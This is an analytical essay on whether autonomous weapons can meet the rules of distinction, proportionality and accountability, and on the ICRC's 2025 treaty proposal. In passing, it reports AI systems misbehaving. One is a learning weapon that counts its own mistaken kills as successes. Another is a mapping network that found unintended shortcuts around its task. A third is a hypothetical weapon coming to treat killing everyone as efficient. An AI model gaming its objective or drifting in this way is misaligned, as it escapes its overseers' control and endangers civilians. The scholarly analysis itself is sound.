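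This works best against equipment. Wood notes that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development are made to destroy things such as tanks, ships and missiles, and that nobody is likely to mistake a warship for a civilian vessel. But some anti-tank weapons detect heavy vehicles by sound or ground vibration and could attack a bulldozer. A commander can deal with that by checking whether there is a building site nearby.

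People are harder to classify because their status depends on what they are doing and why. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, held that distinction requires advanced observation and recognition, as well as judgement based on awareness of the situation. Wood cites Winter's article to support his claim that machines can already recognise uniforms. But a robot running a fixed algorithm relies on judgements its programmer made months earlier, for situations he could only imagine.

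A robot could misjudge whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must support one side of the conflict against another. Vestner thinks that sensors can observe the harm and the causation, but that the link to the conflict depends on what the person seems to intend. He expects armies to infer this intent from behaviour, by listing in advance the kinds of action that count. But a shopkeeper might shoot at two soldiers to stop them looting his shop and beating his son. He has not joined the war, but a robot programmed to attack anyone who fires at friendly troops would kill him.

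Wood proposes a cautious version, which treats people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part in hostilities. He thinks a person's use of a weapon will usually provide that evidence, and he is probably right that most people who shoot at soldiers are fighters. A human soldier arriving at the shop might make the same mistake as the robot, but he could also shout, take cover and notice the boy.

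Wood makes a similar point about surrender, which a soldier must express clearly. Machines can learn to recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, and some already do. An infantryman has a greater legal duty towards a wounded soldier in the same trench than a pilot overhead does, because he can see more. Wood would judge a robot's duty by its distance and its sensors. On its own, this rule would let an army reduce its duties by buying cheaper cameras. The duty to choose weapons that spare civilians makes this harder where civilians are present, but it does not cover wounded soldiers.

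Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, gives a more general reason to doubt that programmers can write the rules down. He argues that abstract rules are difficult to follow because they are heterogeneous, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them takes "global reasoning". The Protocol illustrates all three difficulties. It combines absolute prohibitions with a requirement to weigh lives against military advantage. The "use" of a bridge may mean tanks crossing it or a sniper hiding underneath. A fact far outside the robot's field of view, such as a ceasefire signed an hour ago, can change whether an attack is lawful.

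### Robots that learn from battle

A learning robot adjusts its own criteria based on experience. It might discover that fighters in one valley travel in pairs on motorcycles and start to give weight to this without being told to. That could make it better than a fixed robot at recognising enemies who do not wear uniforms.

The test record also becomes less reliable once the robot has revised its criteria. If testers watched it encounter 1,000 civilians without a mistake, those trials were of an earlier version. The commander who sends it out in the sixth week of a campaign has evidence about the robot of the first week, which makes it harder for him to fulfil his duty to take feasible precautions. Wood replies that learning systems still execute processes, sometimes with a random spread, and that a commander needs only enough predictability for the mission at hand. Testers can measure a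 random spread if it stays the same, but if the system keeps changing, the commander would have to freeze it and test it again from time to time.

The robot must also learn from accurate data. After a strike, it seldom receives confirmation of who was killed. If its software records two men on a motorcycle as fighters because it attacked them, it will count their deaths as a success and become more likely to make similar attacks, even if the men were brothers on their way to market. A person has to investigate and correct the record, which is slow and often dangerous work in a war.

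Most military AI of the mid-2020s learns in a more limited way. Engineers train an image-recognition program on labelled pictures, test it and install it. If it stops learning at that point, it behaves in the field like Krupiy's fixed robots, except that no programmer wrote its criteria and perhaps nobody can state them. Vestner's examples include Project Maven, an American program that detects and classifies objects in video, and TALIOS, a pod on the French Rafale fighter that helps to recognise targets. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) therefore treats weapons completely beyond human control as largely conceptual, but acknowledges that people have fewer and fewer ways to intervene.

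Training in advance does not solve the problem of the invented town. If engineers set the program's confidence scores using test pictures in which half the people were fighters, a score of 95% will greatly overstate the certainty where only one adult in 20 is a fighter, unless somebody corrects the score. Bo adds that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting.

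### Robots that emulate a human brain

A robot that emulated a brain would copy how neurons work together, and its decisions would arise from that, as a person's do. This design comes closest to the human decision-making that Krupiy wants a robot to approximate. If the copy were faithful, the robot could presumably doubt, recognise a surrender and imagine why a man might be digging at night. A judge could perhaps also ask it how the situation had appeared.

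An emulated human brain might also panic. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their screens under stress, and an emulation of any of them could do the same. Engineers might try to remove an emulation's fear, but that would change the mind they had copied, and they could not assume its judgement was still sound. They could, however, test one in thousands of simulated encounters, which would provide the sort of error statistics that nobody has for soldiers. Mass production would add a risk, because 30 copies of one brain would all make the same mistake about the same kind of person, while prejudices vary among the soldiers in a platoon.

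The emulation also makes it harder to defend Wood's claim that weapons are never agents. He would have to explain why a copied brain only executes processes when the original makes decisions. If the copy does decide, it might be among "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the law has no means of punishing it.

Such a robot is still remote. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human one. Engineers have found another route to human-like judgement, which Krupiy's categories do not cover. Large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone deploys them, and they can reason about situations that no programmer specified. A model of this kind might well identify the farmer's turn to receive water, or the man burying his dog, as a possible explanation.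 A commander would still have to find out how often it misjudged people digging beside that road.

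## Later citation, Krupiy's later work and the case for new rules

Few later writers seem to have engaged with *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts*. The LAWS & War Crimes Project placed it under "Regulation" in its 2019 reading list, among 55 entries. The compilers called this a working list, did not claim it was exhaustive, and did not comment on the entries.

*Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, Hughes's 2020 doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, lists both the 2015 article and Krupiy's 2018 article on accountability in its bibliography, misspelling her name as "Kruipy". Its long chapter on the rules of targeting covers many of the same problems, including doubt, surrender and civilians who join the fighting. But Hughes argues that machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgments these rules require, so people must make the key decisions. Anyone who accepts this has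 little reason to ask what qualities would let a robot make those decisions.

McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019) surveyed the debate over who is accountable for a robot's unlawful killings. It appeared in the journal that had published Krupiy four years earlier, but none of its 120 footnotes cites her. Jensen did not cite her either.

Krupiy had a lot of competition. Eleven of the 55 entries in the Geneva list date from 2015, including one article on surrender and another on proportionality. Interest was also moving towards accountability. McDougall suggests this was partly because many other questions depended on what future machines would be like, which nobody could know. Krupiy took up accountability herself in 2018.

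### Who answers for a robot's attack

In *Regulating a Game Changer*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, Krupiy rejects treating autonomous weapons as moral agents and spreads criminal accountability among people, which her subtitle calls a "distributed approach". Governments agreed in 2018, in the group of experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva, that accountability cannot pass to machines. It is harder to decide which people should be accountable, and for what.

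Hughes sorts them into four "layers of control" around the weapon. Political leaders decide whether to fight with such weapons. Procurement officials review and approve them, developers decide how the weapons recognise targets and civilians, and commanders decide how to use them in an attack. He regards the weapon as the legal agent of all these people, who act through it.

A prosecutor would still have to prove what each of them knew and intended. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires that the accused meant to attack civilians. Awareness that civilians will die can support a murder charge. But in the 2014 case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges interpreted that awareness to mean "virtual certainty", so knowingly taking an unreasonable risk is not enough.

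Some cases would still be easy. McDougall gives the examples of an operator who deliberately enters unlawful targets and a commander who keeps using a robot after learning that a programming error makes it fire indiscriminately. In her hard case, a robot has passed its legal review and extensive testing, and everyone uses it as intended, but it does something nobody predicted and kills civilians before anyone can stop it.

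Spreading accountability does not solve this case by itself. If the minister, the reviewer, the programmer and the officer all took proper care, none of them had the knowledge that the crime requires, and their states of mind cannot be combined to supply it. A distributed scheme would need a lower standard of fault for at least some of them. McDougall reviews two such proposals. Geoffrey Corn would hold officials who buy and field the weapon responsible for foreseeable failures of review, while Neha Jain would prosecute the commander who authorised its use and should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Both would encourage diligence, but neither would convict anyone in this case. Hin-Yan Liu would make it a crime to bring such systems to the battlefield at all, which would close the gap by effectively banning them.

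Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, favour applying command responsibility to AI target selection. This doctrine makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he should have known about and failed to prevent. The lower standard is attractive, but McDougall points out that nearly all the case law requires a real dereliction of duty. In 2018 the Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges thought the trial court had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander, and an officer whose robot is 200 kilometres away could make a similar argument.

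Scharf and Bazzy draw on AI systems used in Gaza, where the doctrine is more likely to apply. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, as +972 Magazine's source described, has arguably neglected his duty, whereas nobody has done so in the hard case. *Warfare* (2026) likewise suggests that the human operator may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, since somebody decided to use it.

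McDougall concludes that criminal law is the wrong place to settle whether armies may have these weapons. A soldier who kills a civilian through exhaustion or an honest mistake usually commits no war crime, so a ban on everything that can cause deaths no one can be punished for would also cover soldiers. States can amend criminal law to make someone liable for a robot's errors, but they first have to decide whether to accept the risk. The comparison with soldiers is fair for a single mistake, but a faulty robot may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type may fail at the same time. This is a good reason to limit what one robot can do in one mission, whether or not anyone could be prosecuted for its errors.

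### Using AI to judge commanders in Ukraine

Krupiy (2024) returned to the reasonable military commander in *What role artificial intelligence could play*, a post on EJIL: Talk! The post opens with Russia's attack on Kyiv and Kharkiv on 23 January 2024, in which air defences shot down 21 of 41 missiles. Krupiy suggests that lawyers and civil society use AI to help assess whether a human commander attacked in order to terrorise civilians. *Additional Protocol I* prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population, and the ICTY convicted Galić on this basis for the shelling and sniping at Sarajevo.

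Purpose is hard to prove without orders or witnesses. Krupiy proposes using AI to help estimate how far an operation departed from what a "reasonable" commander would have planned and carried out. Suppose an analyst knows where the 20 missiles that got through landed. Software could compare those locations with nearby military objectives and the missile's usual accuracy. If missiles that normally land within 20 metres of the aim point repeatedly struck housing a kilometre from any military objective, error would become a less plausible explanation. But jamming or a damaged guidance system can send a missile off course, and the analyst may not know what intelligence the commander had about a building.

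Krupiy insists that AI should supplement, not replace, the traditional evaluation. The findings would help lawyers and campaigners put pressure on governments, which does not require the level of proof needed in a criminal court. Krupiy (2024) also published a longer version in *Tiempo de Paz*, a Madrid-based journal.

The proposal mostly fits her 2015 article. Both use the human commander as the standard, and an investigator has time to check the software's result, whereas nobody can undo a robot's missile strike. The two are still in tension, because software needs a model of a reasonable commander to estimate what one would have done, and a robot would need much the same model to make its own targeting decisions. An army may ask why a model good enough to help accuse a general should not advise the general beforehand, or control a robot. The accusation would be less convincing if the model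 were too crude for those uses.

Krupiy can avoid most of this difficulty if the software reports only what it can measure, such as the distance from each impact to the nearest barracks and how unusual the pattern was compared with other bombardments. A person would then decide whether a reasonable commander could have had a good reason for the pattern. Comparisons that go further would face the same shortage of agreed examples that makes proportionality hard to teach to a machine.

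Krupiy has since written more broadly about AI. Newcastle Law School's blog *Constitutionalism and Governance* (2024) lists her essay on how the United Kingdom governs AI. According to her profile on EJIL: Talk!, she is interested in how new technologies affect society and how the norms of international law can "remain relevant" as technology develops. The latter interest is close to the aim of her 2015 article.

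### Whether transposing existing rules is enough

Hughes thinks the rules Krupiy set out to transpose are sufficient in most cases. If the people in each of his four layers apply the law correctly, the weapon is left with only the freedom that the law permits. He also doubts that states will agree on anything new. But his conclusion depends on officials interpreting their duty to review weapons flexibly enough to consider autonomy, and on people keeping a significant role for the foreseeable future.

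McDougall quotes other defenders of present law, who believe it already covers unpredictable robots. Charles Dunlap argues that deploying a weapon one expects to attack "unforeseeably" is itself a punishable breach. Timothy McFarland holds that an attack is illegal if nobody can take sufficient precautions to ensure that the weapon strikes only lawful targets, and that taking those precautions amounts to control over the weapon. Schmitt dismissed the idea of robots going rogue as an invention of Hollywood.

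McDougall is not convinced, because no test can cover every situation and she does not think the law demands a perfect success rate. A commander might therefore lawfully deploy a robot that later behaves in ways nobody expected. She cites a neural network that Stanford and Google researchers had trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It found ways around the task that nobody had asked for or ruled out. Schmitt himself later wrote that an expert could not absolutely exclude the possibility that a learning weapon would come to treat killing everyone as more efficient than picking out lawful targets.

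The ICRC calls for a new treaty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 that it reissued in March 2026. It agrees that existing law applies and already rules out some autonomous weapons. It considers a weapon potentially indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how the weapon works after activation and the user cannot understand or predict the result. That would put the legality of Krupiy's learning robots in doubt, at least those that keep learning during a mission.

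The ICRC also interprets commanders' duties strictly. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so he must assess in advance every strike it could make throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. A commander could perhaps do this for a gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles for an hour, but could hardly do it for a robot that roams a city.

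Craig Martin, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that the law itself needs to be adapted, especially the rules on proportionality. One gap is that the Protocol prohibits a disproportionate "attack" but does not specify whether that means the whole mission or each strike. In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends a robot to destroy ten lorries, and the military advantage would justify at most one civilian death per lorry. He expects nine of the strikes to kill no civilians and one to kill five, but cannot tell which one. The expected toll over the whole mission is half a death per lorry, which is within the limit, but the one strike that kills five people for one lorry exceeds it.

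On the ICRC's view, the commander may not launch the robot, because every possible strike must be lawful. Britain could take a different view, since it declared on ratifying the Protocol that it would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole. The Rome Statute does not settle the matter because, as McDougall notes, it punishes disproportionate attacks only in wars between states and requires harm that is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. This uncertainty about what counts as one attack is a better argument for a new rule than the general vagueness of proportionality. Human forces have long applied that rule despite its vagueness, whereas a commander who approves each strike separately rarely has to decide whether ten of them count as one attack.

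The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and all those designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, with limits on their targets and on the area and duration of their use, and a person would have to be able to intervene in time and switch them off. Armies already observe many of these limits, usually keeping such weapons away from civilians and having an operator watch them. The ICRC wants to make the limits binding before armies relax them, just as states banned blinding lasers before armies had widely used them.

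Under such a treaty, much of Krupiy's inquiry would no longer matter in practice. A robot that may not target people does not need to judge whether a farmer is joining the fighting, and proportionality seldom arises where there are no civilians. But the ban would apply even where a robot would do less harm. For example, Wood's small drone could not enter the command centre, although the guided bomb that kills all the cleaners might remain lawful.

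Defenders of present law can also ask why states need a treaty if existing rules already impose strict limits. The ICRC answers that a treaty would make the law clearer, and the disagreement with Jensen over whether a human must make the assessments in Article 57 shows that the law is unclear. States that joined the treaty would settle such points among themselves, though the United States might well stay out, as it has with the Protocol.

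A narrower weakness of the proposal is that the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out computer systems that help people decide, so its proposed ban on targeting humans would not cover Lavender. An army could replace a forbidden robot with a similar system and an officer who hardly checks the names it produces.
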